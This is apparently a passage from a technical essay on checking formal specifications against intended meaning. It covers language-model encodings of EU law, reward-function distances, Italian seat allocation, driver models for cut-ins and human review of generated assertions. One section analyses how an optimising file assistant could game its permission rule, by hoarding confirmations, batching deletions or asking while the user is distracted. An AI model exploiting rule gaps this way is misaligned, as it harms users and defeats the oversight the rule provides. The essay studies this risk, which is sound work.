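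Logicians call such a pattern a prime implicant of the disagreement. It is a set of facts that guarantees different verdicts from the two candidates, whatever else is true, and removing any fact from the set would lose that guarantee. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the idea with an invented law on data retention. Under this law, an organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The law lists two conditions for deletion, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, without putting "and" or "or" between them.

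One encoding, A, takes either condition to be enough, and the other, B, requires both. B also splits the erasure request into two channels through which it can arrive, and nothing in A corresponds to these. The deepest concepts that the two encodings share are therefore the legal basis (*b*), the expired period (*p*) and the erasure request (*e*). Vernie and Grabmair call this set the interface. They treat its members as simple yes-or-no facts and ignore whatever lies below. The rules for keeping the data become

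A: b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

B: b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

and they disagree exactly when b holds and one, but only one, of p and e does. There are two minimal patterns: a legal basis and an expired period with no request, and a legal basis and a request with no expired period.

To find such patterns automatically, their program repeats four steps. First, it uses the solver to find any case of disagreement that no earlier pattern covers. Second, it identifies which facts of that case are enough to force the disagreement and discards the rest. Third, it tests the remaining facts by removing each in turn, and keeps only those that are necessary. Fourth, it adds a clause that excludes the new pattern. The program stops when the solver proves that no disagreements are left.

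On three-step histories, the file rules COUNT and RUN disagree if the user confirms first, the assistant deletes third, and the event in between is not a confirmation. This single minimal pattern covers both *cdd* and *cnd*. But of these two histories, RUN admits only *cdd* and COUNT admits only *cnd*, so a user who approves of the pattern has not chosen either rule. It is safer to search separately for cases that only COUNT admits and cases that only RUN admits.

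### Nine models, ten provisions

Vernie and Grabmair asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to encode ten provisions of European Union law. The provisions came from data protection, consumer law, digital markets, the AI Act, public procurement and state aid. Each encoding was a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations, ending in one legal consequence such as "the data subject has a right to erasure". This produced 90 encodings, with 36 possible pairs for each provision and 360 in total.

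For each pair, Vernie and Grabmair calculated coverage, the geometric mean of the shares of each tree's concepts that lie at or above the interface. In the data-retention example, all five concepts in A and five of the seven in B do, so coverage is 0.85. Equivalence means little when coverage is low. Below 0.2, 97% of pairs came out as equivalent, mainly because there was almost nothing left on which the trees could differ. They therefore kept the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4.

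About half of these pairs were equivalent, at least down to the interface. The other half differed, some by a single pattern and some by thousands, up to 58,283. The rank correlation between a pair's coverage and its number of patterns was only 0.09, so knowing that most of two encodings' concepts match up barely helps to predict how many disagreements remain.

I would not read the correlation as showing that similarity of structure is irrelevant.

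Pairs that share more concepts have more inputs on which they can differ, and this raises the count even if their encodings are more alike. The count is also a crude measure of disagreement, because one short pattern may cover half of all possible cases while a thousand long ones may cover very few.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings disagreed with 71% of those they were paired with, and Qwen 3.5's with 32%. Vernie and Grabmair warn against using these rates to rank the models by quality, since a model that disagrees with the others may be the correct one.

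Lawyers cannot review thousands of patterns, so Vernie and Grabmair grouped them by the point in the trees where the disagreement starts. They kept the pattern with the fewest facts from each group, up to 25 patterns for each provision. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the 148 selected patterns into short stories.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer people's race. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Does Article 5 prohibit this system?

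The encodings from four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3) imply that it is, and those from four others (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5) imply that it is not. The ninth model's encoding did not contain the relevant fork. The first group's encodings apply the law enforcement exception only if the data were lawfully acquired, while the second group's treat law enforcement as a separate exception. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same clause, so the split reflects a real ambiguity in the text, on which Vernie and Grabmair take no side.

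### What the stories add and what the comparison misses

A story that illustrates a pattern always adds details to it. Suppose we present *cdd* to a user as "you select two files, click OK once, and the assistant deletes both". She will probably approve, because selecting two files suggests that she wants both gone. If we say instead that she clicked OK for one file and the assistant deleted it and then the next one, she will probably object. Both stories fit *cdd*, so her answer depends on details that the candidates' vocabulary leaves out, which suggests that the vocabulary needs another distinction.

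Vernie and Grabmair did not test how faithfully their stories represent the patterns. In the AI Act story, for example, the police system has an additional medical purpose, although the exception in dispute does not mention medicine. They also relied on a language model to decide which concepts in different encodings correspond. They chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it was the only one of three candidate models that gave consistent matchings over repeated runs on all three test provisions, but consistency does not show that the matchings are correct. When they inspected the matchings, they found them mostly accurate, though some concepts that belonged together had not been matched.

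Even a perfect matcher would not expose errors that the candidates share. Another of the stories, about an unfair clause in a gym contract, illustrates this. Under EU consumer contract rules, it matters whether the customer could negotiate a term individually. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as "not individually negotiated" only if the gym had drafted it in advance and could not prove that negotiation took place. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted either condition, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

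The comparison exposed Kimi's mistake. But GLM and Kimi had both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, when the directive gives it only as one standard case. Comparing the two could not reveal this shared error, so Vernie and Grabmair had to find it by reading the encodings. Adding a more independent candidate can help, as PER-FILE did for the file assistant, but only if its author happens not to share the error.

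### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Reward functions rank behaviour instead of admitting or forbidding it, so the case that distinguishes two of them is a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. One can also measure how far apart the functions are overall.

Subtracting one reward function's values from another's is a poor measure of how much the two disagree. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values but not the ranking of policies, while two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are numerically close but rank policies in reverse order. Potential-based shaping also changes the values without changing the best policy. A useful distance has to remove differences in scale and shaping before it compares the functions. It should be a pseudometric, which can assign distance zero to two functions that are not identical, as *Reward Distance Comparisons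 Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first widely used distance of this kind, EPIC. It replaces the reward for going from state s to s′ by action a with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If someone has added a potential to the reward, the second and third terms cancel its effect at s′ and at s, and the last removes any constant that is left. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions, which does not depend on their scale, and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. The result is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites.

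*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also account for how the environment responds to actions. Calculating one involves standardising each reward function, dividing it by its size, and measuring the gap between the results. One way to standardise is to pick any fixed policy, calculate the value V of following it from each state, and replace each reward R with R − V(s) + γV(s′).

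In the two-state file assistant example, R is the original reward function, R′ is its shaped version, and Q is the altered version that gives a reward of ½ for deleting without permission. The fixed policy is "always wait". Under R and Q, waiting has value 0 in both states, so standardising changes nothing. Under R′, it has value 0 in state N and −5 − 2½ − 1¼ − … = −10 in state P. The standardised reward for asking is therefore 3 − 0 + ½(−10) = −2, as it was in R.

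| State and action | R | R′ | R′ standardised | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N: ask | −2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| N: delete without permission | −6 | −6 | −6 | ½ |
| P: delete | 7 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| P: wait | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

R and R′ now coincide, so their distance is 0. Dividing each column by its length (√89 for R and √53.25 for Q) and taking the straight-line distance between the results puts R and Q 0.74 apart, on a scale from 0 to 2. Even while the user is answering, an assistant that always waits ranks higher under R than one that always deletes without permission, but lower under Q.

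If the user goes on holiday, asking never leads to state P, and only the three actions in N remain. The distance between R and Q rises to 1.36. These figures depend on the standardisation method. Choosing the smallest function in each equivalence class, which Skalse and colleagues also allow, gives 1.11 and 1.66 instead. Distances are comparable only if the same method produced them.

### What a small distance guarantees

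A STARC distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies identically in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also bound the loss, under the first reward function, from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the second. As a share of the total reward at stake, this loss is at most a constant times the distance, and for some switch it is at least a smaller constant times the distance. The worst possible loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

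EPIC gives only an upper bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments, since in some environments actions make no difference and every policy does equally well. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a small distance for an office where users answer promptly gives no assurance about an office where they are away.

EPIC's upper bound covers other environments, but it can be very loose. For two states, three actions and γ = ½, with all transitions weighted equally, it allows a loss of up to 384 times the product of the distance and the root mean square of the rewards. The bound is informative only if the distance is below a few hundredths.

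In practice, the distances do better than their worst-case bounds suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and found that the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, where they could only estimate the distances from samples, the estimates put four alternative reward functions in the expected order. But the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward function was 0.90, though the correct distance was 0.

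The choice of samples also matters. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one everywhere except near a remote spot that it rewards more than the real goal. When they sampled the movements of an expert heading straight for the goal, the EPIC distance between the two was 0.00005. When they mixed in random movements, it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as agents trained on the worst reward functions in the experiment.

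Gleave and colleagues suggest using distances to sort learned reward functions into clusters, on the grounds that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. That holds only if the learning methods make independent mistakes, and the gym contract shows how two encodings can make the same mistake. A distance also does not identify the situation in which two functions disagree. The distance of 0.74 between R and Q is a reason to look for such a situation, but someone still has to think of the user's holiday as a case on which they disagree.

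## Measuring the outcomes each candidate would produce

A distinguishing case shows where two candidates disagree, but not how much the choice between them matters. COUNT and RUN disagree about *cdd* and *cnd*, which would hardly matter if users never produced those histories or never minded the result. To measure the difference, an engineer can run every candidate on the same records, or in the same simulator, and add up the harm its mistakes cause. Only the distinguishing cases need counting, because cases where all the candidates agree add the same amount to every total.

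The totals are meaningful only after the engineer has settled how often each case occurs, what the system does when the rule stops it, and how bad each kind of error is.

### Ten thousand invented sessions

Suppose the engineer has records of 10,000 sessions (all numbers in this example are invented). In 400 of them, the user confirms once and the assistant deletes two files in a row (*cdd*). In 40 of those, the user did not want the second deletion. Another 250 sessions contain *cnd*, and in 75 of those the user no longer wanted the deletion by the time it happened. No session contains both patterns, and the four candidates differ only on these two patterns.

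When a rule forbids a deletion, the assistant asks the user again, and the user answers correctly. The prompt is needless if she wanted the deletion all along, and each needless prompt carries a penalty of 1. Other prompts carry no penalty. An unwanted deletion carries a penalty of *w*, so *w* is the number of needless prompts that would be as bad as losing one file.

SESSION allows all the disputed deletions, so it causes 40 + 75 = 115 unwanted deletions and no prompts. IMMEDIATE requires a prompt every time, and 360 + 175 = 535 of those prompts are needless. COUNT requires a prompt in the *cdd* sessions but not in the *cnd* sessions, and RUN does the opposite.

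| Candidate | Unwanted deletions | Needless prompts | Total cost | *w* = 2 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESSION | 115 | 0 | 115*w* | **230** | 575 | 1,380 |
| IMMEDIATE | 0 | 535 | 535 | 535 | 535 | **535** |
| COUNT | 75 | 360 | 360 + 75*w* | 510 | 735 | 1,260 |
| RUN | 40 | 175 | 175 + 40*w* | 255 | **375** | 655 |

SESSION is cheapest when *w* is below 7/3, RUN from there up to 9, and IMMEDIATE above 9. COUNT is never cheapest.

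Each threshold is the odds that users wanted the deletion. In the *cdd* sessions, users wanted the second deletion 360 times and did not want it 40 times. The odds are 9 to 1, so allowing it is worthwhile only if an unwanted deletion is less than nine times as bad as a needless prompt. In the *cnd* sessions the odds are 175 to 75, or 7 to 3. COUNT would be the best rule only if *w* were above 9, to justify asking about *cdd*, and also below 7/3, to justify not asking about *cnd*, which is impossible. It is worse than RUN by 185 + 35*w*, whatever *w* is.

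The engineer can therefore reject COUNT without knowing how bad it is to lose a file. Choosing between the other three requires a value for *w*. Another 10,000 sessions of the same kind would not provide one, because the records show what users wanted but not how much they minded not getting it. A user might put *w* at 2 when clearing out old screenshots and at 1,000 when the folder contains her thesis, and many users would have no figure in mind.

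### What the totals take for granted

COUNT loses because of how these users behave. In another office, people might often intend one click to cover only one file, but rarely change their minds after an interruption. If 120 of the 400 second deletions and 25 of the 250 delayed ones were unwanted, the two groups' odds would be swapped. COUNT would then be the best choice between 7/3 and 9, and RUN would never be the best choice.

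Even in the first office, the odds are estimates. With 40 unwanted deletions out of 400, a rough 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 7% to 13%, so the threshold of 9 could be anywhere from about 7 to 13. An engineer who thinks *w* is around 10 does not have enough data to choose between RUN and IMMEDIATE.

Records also depend on the rule the assistant was following when they were made. An assistant that obeyed IMMEDIATE would have asked before the second deletion, and its log would show *cdcd*. Its records would contain no *cdd* and no *cnd*, no matter how many users had meant a single click to cover two files. To compare the candidates on such a log, the engineer must work out what would have happened under a different rule, which requires assumptions about both the assistant and the user.

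The calculation assumed, for example, that users read the prompts. If they instead approve a third of unwanted deletions by reflex, prompts prevent only two thirds of the losses they were meant to prevent. The thresholds then rise from 7/3 and 9 to 3½ and 13½, so prompting less is the better policy over a wider range. If the assistant gave up silently instead of asking, a forbidden deletion would leave the job unfinished, and 1 would probably be too low a value for that harm.

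### One election, three readings of the law

Elections are well suited to testing this method on real data because the votes are on record and the result under the law can be calculated from them. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) applies three readings of the Italian electoral law to the votes from the 2022 general election.

The law first fixes how many of the 245 proportional seats in the Chamber of Deputies each party or coalition receives nationally. It then spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. If a party's votes in a constituency entitle it to 2.6 seats, it gets two outright, and any seats left over go to the parties with the largest fractions. A party that has already reached its national total receives no more leftover seats. The law does not say at what point to check this, and an earlier analysis by Crafa had found three ways to do it:

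- The sequential reading finishes one constituency before starting the next, and checks the totals as it goes.
- The two-pass reading, which resembles an Italian law of 1993, hands out the whole seats everywhere first. It then distributes the leftover seats constituency by constituency, checking as it goes.
- The official reading also starts with the whole seats everywhere, but checks only once. It then distributes all the leftover seats, and finally transfers seats from parties that have too many to parties that have too few.

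Coppola first tested his program against the real result. Under the official reading, its output matched the name of the person elected in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. The other two are among four seats that a committee of the Chamber placed under formal investigation in 2025. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because 146 of the 391 seats went to district winners whom none of the three readings affects. Coppola also corrected three details of the program after first comparing the names, but he settled each one from the official minutes. All three belong to steps that the readings share, so the corrections cannot have created the differences between readings.

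With the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, four deputies are elected only under the sequential reading and four others only under the official one. In Sardinia, for example, the last leftover seat goes to the Five Star Movement under the official reading, with a fraction of 0.678. Under the sequential reading, the Movement has already passed its national total by then, so the seat goes to the centre-left, whose fraction of 0.006 is the smallest in the election. The effects extend to Lombardy, where Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party, is elected only under the official reading.

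The sequential reading's result also depends on the order in which the constituencies are taken. Coppola tried 1,000 random orders and got 560 distinct results. This is a minimum that grows as more orders are tried, since the first 200 gave 161. In 29% of the orders, one or two seats were left that no rule in the text could fill. In another 9%, every seat was filled but the parties' totals changed. Coppola proved that the official reading gives the same result in every order for elections without ties.

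The apparent size of the disagreement depends on what one counts. The sequential and official readings, in the worksheets' order, give every party the same number of seats, so comparing party strength would show no difference. The disagreements in Horowitz's comparison of Alaskan counting rules were also invisible if one looked only at who won. Coppola counts people because the Italian constitution makes each deputy a representative of the nation, free to vote against the party line.

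Noise in the data does not explain the eight names. The public vote counts differ from the certified ones by up to 0.06%. When Coppola changed every list's count by that much, and by considerably more, the same differences between the readings appeared every time.

Outcomes can rule out a candidate here too. An unfilled seat is a failure by almost any standard, and the two-pass reading leaves two seats unfilled even in the official order, as its predecessor did in 1994, 1996 and 2001. But when four deputies replace four others, there is nothing like *w* to apply. The user of the file assistant could say which deletions she had not wanted, but nobody can tell from the votes whether Bossi should have a seat without relying on the disputed rule. The simulation shows how large the disagreement is, but not which side is wrong. Coppola accepts that lawyers, using context and established practice,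 might well conclude that only the official reading is legally valid.

### How far behind is far enough?

Bad outcomes are easier to define for driving rules, since everybody wants to avoid a crash. But crashes on the road are too rare for engineers to compare rules by crash counts, so they use physics and simulation.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye for what a self-driving car must do to avoid causing an accident. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care, and requires such an interpretation to be useful as well as verifiable. Its example of one that isn't useful takes "careful" to mean that a car must never affect other road users. That reading is valid, but a car that obeyed it could hardly drive, much as an assistant can satisfy all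 four file rules by never deleting a file.

The best-known part of RSS is its minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula describes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at the rate a throughout the response time and covers the distance given by the first two terms. It then brakes at b_r, the rate it is guaranteed to achieve, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop. Meanwhile the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_f, and the last term is its stopping distance. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

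Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². If the rear car can be sure of braking at 4 m/s², the required distance is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79.1 m.

If it can be sure of 8 m/s², the third term falls to 60.1 m and the required distance to 19.1 m.

An engineer could prove both distances safe, given the braking that each assumes. "Keep a safe distance" becomes many candidates, one for each value of b_r, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one over another. Their outcomes differ a great deal. If a car follows at 19.1 m on a wet road that limits its braking to 4 m/s², and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the two collide in the formula's worst case with a speed difference of about 13 m/s. A car that follows at 79.1 m when it could brake at 8 m/s² leaves an extra 60 m of road empty for no benefit.

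The distance could vary with the conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that a single worst-case distance, long enough for an icy hill, would make a vehicle nobody wants to use on dry, flat roads. It proposes dividing the conditions into narrow ranges and proving safety within each. The car then has to detect which range it is in, which shifts part of the difficulty from the formula to the sensors.

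### Four models of a driver facing a cut-in

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes simulated drivers. If a simulated driver avoids a crash in a given situation, the automated system should avoid it too, so the choice of driver model helps determine what the specification requires.

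The hardest situation is often a cut-in, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared four models of how the following car should react, including their own, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022).

| Model | When it brakes | How hard |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule (Regulation 157) | the other car is 0.3 m inside the lane and impact is too near | 6 m/s² |
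| Competent and careful driver (Regulation 157) | the other car has clearly left its usual path and impact is at most 2 s away | 7.6 m/s² |
| RSS | the gaps ahead and to the side are both too small | full braking |
| Fuzzy Safety Model (Mattas and colleagues) | the two paths are likely to cross and the gap is shrinking | gently at first, then up to 6 m/s² |

The time to collision is how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed. Under the first rule, a collision counts as preventable if this time is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. When a car at 60 km/h approaches one at 10 km/h, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 m.

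The Fuzzy Safety Model calculates the gap that would be enough with comfortable braking and the shorter gap that would be enough with maximum braking. As the actual gap shrinks from the longer to the shorter, braking rises steadily from zero to the comfortable rate, and it rises further if a crash is imminent. Mattas and colleagues set the comfortable rate at 3 m/s², but the regulation's version, which *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements, uses 4 m/s².

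Even the careful driver model has two versions. In the version by Mattas and colleagues, the driver's reaction time begins once the other car has moved 0.72 m beyond its usual sideways wandering. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger after the wandering ends. The two versions agree if the other car drifts sideways at 1.8 m/s. At half that speed, the first driver starts to react 0.4 seconds later than the second, which is a long time when a car is cutting in.

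#### Simulated cut-ins

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins at many combinations of speed, starting gap and sideways movement, and recorded which ones ended in a crash under each model. The two models from the regulation failed in similar cases because both react only in an emergency. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model reacted earlier and avoided crashes when the other car started far ahead and drifted across slowly. RSS needed slightly less room than the fuzzy model because it brakes hard at once.

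RSS also crashed in a group of cases where none of the other models did. In these, the other car was close, much slower and drifting very gradually into the following car's path. If the following car had kept its speed, it would have passed before the two paths met, but RSS made it brake, which caused the collision. Braking more readily made RSS less safe in these cases, though an engineer could easily have assumed it would make the rule safer.

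These results do not give a crash rate for any model, because the simulation weights every combination of speeds and gaps equally, and the cases in which RSS crashes may be very rare on real motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used the same four models to show that how testers describe a scenario in numbers affects some systems more than others. The choice of test cases can therefore change the ranking even when the rules stay the same.

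Mattas and colleagues also ran the models on recordings of German motorway traffic. The recordings contained no accidents, so a human driver could avoid a collision in every cut-in. A model that braked for everything could do well on these cases, so the team also looked at cars that drove side by side without changing lanes. The abstract of *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* reports that the Fuzzy Safety Model was the most suitable of the four and went into the proposal for amending the regulation. The team had not calibrated any of the models, and because it had designed one of them, its comparison needs an independent check.

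#### Real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues ran such a check on the careful driver model and the Fuzzy Safety Model, both now in the regulation. They took 38 cut-ins from American recordings in which the driver narrowly avoided a crash. They removed the driver's braking from each one and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested began braking and took over. The other car followed its recorded path.

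With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash. The careful driver reacted in 34 cases, braked later than the human in 27 of them, and crashed in three. Its reaction time is fixed and depends only on the other car's position, and all three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases and never crashed.

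The fuzzy model does better if only crashes count, but Olleja and colleagues criticise both models. In one case the fuzzy model braked for a car still two lanes away, and they point out that in the German data it often braked for cars that never crossed the line. They could not measure how often a model brakes needlessly, because the 38 cases they used were all real cut-ins. A needless brake corresponds to a needless prompt from the file assistant, and a crash to an unwanted deletion. Adding crashes and needless brakes together would require their rates in ordinary traffic and a value for *w*.

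A model that reacts too early causes a further problem when it serves as a benchmark. If the other car wobbles harmlessly and then suddenly swerves, the model may already be slowing down because of the wobble. The crash then counts as preventable, although no human driver would have prevented it, and a good automated system may fail the test.

*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the careful driver model, finding that it often brakes early and is too cautious. Olleja and colleagues compared the model with people in near-crashes, where small delays matter, while the later paper compared it with a new method designed to brake smoothly. The later paper's criticism applies to cases where the vehicles' speeds differ only a little. A model with a fixed reaction time can plausibly react too slowly in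 an emergency and brake too abruptly in mild traffic.

### When the system looks for the gaps

In all these comparisons, the distinguishing cases arose by accident, when users clicked once or other drivers cut in. A system that optimises searches for whatever scores best within its rule. That search may itself produce such cases, because an action that the rule wrongly permits can score well.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the rule, and such plans score higher than all others. An assistant that picks a plan at random will exploit the gap 0.01% of the time. If it compares 100 random plans under the same rule and picks the highest-scoring one, the rate rises to about 1%. If it compares 10,000, the rate rises to about 63%, because the chance that none of them exploits the gap is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%.

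The Italian results can be used in the same way. In two of Coppola's 1,000 random orders, the sequential reading moved a seat from Lega to the Democratic Party. A random order would almost never do this, but someone who knew the votes and was free to choose the order could expect to find one that does after about 500 attempts, which would take a computer around a minute.

If the file assistant were trained to free as much disk space as possible with as few prompts as possible, under SESSION it would learn to get one confirmation early and then delete files freely. Under COUNT, it could ask when the user is likely to click yes, keep the unused confirmations, and use them later to delete other files. Under RUN, it would hold back its deletions until the user confirmed one, and then carry them all out without a pause. IMMEDIATE is harder to exploit because each deletion needs its own confirmation,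 but the assistant could still learn to ask when the user is distracted.

This can reverse the earlier ranking. At *w* = 5, RUN had a penalty of 375 and IMMEDIATE had 535. Suppose that under RUN the trained assistant adds a second deletion to 3,600 more sessions, and that users did not want half of these deletions. Unwanted deletions rise from 40 to 1,840, and RUN's penalty rises to 9,375. IMMEDIATE does not permit the extra deletions, so if the assistant does not ask to make them, IMMEDIATE's penalty stays at 535.

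Optimisation magnifies only some disagreements. Cases in which the rule permits something unwanted become more common when the unwanted action also helps the assistant achieve its objective. The size of the increase depends on how widely the assistant searches, and one that merely follows instructions may never find these cases. The assistant gains nothing when the rule makes it ask needlessly, so it has no reason to seek out those cases and some reason to avoid them.

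Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward function shows the effect in at least one simple setting. Its difference from the true reward hardly showed in an expert's movements, but was enough to make an agent trained on it fail.

Car makers can also optimise their designs for an approval test. Mattas and colleagues mention a proposal to let the authorities test any scenario, so that manufacturers cannot fit their designs to a known list. The equivalent for the file assistant is to train a version under each candidate and count the unwanted deletions again, because the original 10,000 sessions cannot contain tricks that no assistant had yet learned.

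## Testing candidates against what people meant

An engineer can count unwanted deletions only if she knows which deletions users wanted, and real logs rarely record this. To test whether a candidate matches what people meant, she can ask people to review it, check whether independently written candidates agree, compare it with records kept by someone else, or trace each formal rule back to a sentence in the original text. A wrong specification can pass any of these tests, but for different reasons, so a candidate that passes several different tests deserves more trust than one that passes the same test many times.

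A specification is sound if it allows only behaviour that people intend, and complete if it allows all the behaviour they intend. If a user thinks of confirmations as tickets, as in COUNT, then SESSION is complete but unsound because it lets the assistant delete too much, and IMMEDIATE is sound but incomplete because it blocks some deletions she wanted.

### Asking people to read the formulas

The obvious test is to show a candidate to someone who knows what it should mean. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well this works. They gave 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions paired with assertions that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's output and raises an error if the check fails. The programmers correctly judged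 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both, at about 4 out of 5, and more experienced programmers did no better.

A programmer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of the assertions under review are correct, an approved one has a 59% chance of being correct.

Adding reviewers may not help much, because people tend to miss the same mistakes. One function in the experiment returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required the answer [1, 1], but the right answer is [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong. A majority vote of five such programmers would catch the mistake less than 1% of the time.

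The experiment counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right output, even if it accepted every wrong one too. So the 49% measures how often people notice that a rule is too strict, and there is less evidence on whether they notice that a rule is too loose. The programmers also rated how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch.

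Plain-English explanations did not help overall, even when they were accurate. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required were harmful. Programmers who read them judged 54% of assertions rightly, compared with 63% for those who read no explanation, and they were more confident. (The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with accurate explanations.)

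Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while making these judgements. Many compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through a counterexample, but usually to confirm what they already suspected. This suggests that a mistake that arouses no suspicion will often survive. One such mistake is G(d → c), the botched version of IMMEDIATE that forbids every deletion. It mentions deletion and confirmation in the right order, so a reviewer who checks clause by clause will find both.

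Experts also miss such mistakes. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for the same shared-elements task that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty result always satisfies this, even when the lists have elements in common. An automated check found the gap, which one closes by replacing "if" with "if and only if". (Lahiri calls this specification sound but incomplete because he uses the two words the other way round. In the terms used here it is complete but unsound.)

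### Asking for verdicts on cases

A reviewer may find it easier to judge a case than a formula. To judge G(d → c), she has to think about every history it could apply to, whereas to judge *cd* she only has to say whether the assistant may delete a file just after the user has confirmed. She will say yes, and since the formula forbids *cd*, it is wrong. Similarly, nearly all programmers would agree that the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 share only the element 1, although nine in ten overlooked an assertion that implied otherwise.

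Some experimental evidence supports this. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, takes a request in English, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output, and the user says whether the output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the input might be the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, with the output 2, 2. Answering no rules out every program that keeps repeats. Users can also answer "undefined" if they have no view. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less demanding.

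This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the developers were judging programs, not formulas. The study was also small. TiCoder discards the programs that the user's answers rule out, so some of the gain may come from having fewer bad programs left to judge. Judging formulas by the cases they accept does seem easier for machines. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a specification by trying to prove that it accepts particular right and wrong outputs, because such proofs are much easier than proving two specifications equivalent. Even these proofs are hard to automate. The best of six models could prove that an expert-written specification accepted all its right outputs for only 30% of the tasks.

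Cases have to be chosen carefully because people tire. Participants in a pilot study by Kaufman and colleagues began to lose attention after ten items. A solver can find two cases, *cdd* and *cnd*, that are enough to pick out one candidate from SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN. But if a user answers each question as she intends 90% of the time, and her slips are independent, she will pick the right candidate only 81% of the time.

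It also helps to ask about a few cases on which all the candidates agree. One such question would show the engineer that all four rules let the assistant delete the thesis when the user confirmed the deletion of a draft. She won't learn this if she asks only about *cdd* and *cnd*.

### Why the most common reading can be wrong

A language model can write thirty candidates in a few minutes, so a quick alternative to human review is to generate many and keep the most common one. Two candidates count as the same if a solver proves them equivalent. This works well if each attempt is more likely to be right than to make any particular mistake, since the right reading will then tend to be the most common.

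*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail. Its example is task 135 in HumanEval, the set of programming exercises that Kaufman and colleagues also took their functions from. Given a list of numbers, a program must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1.

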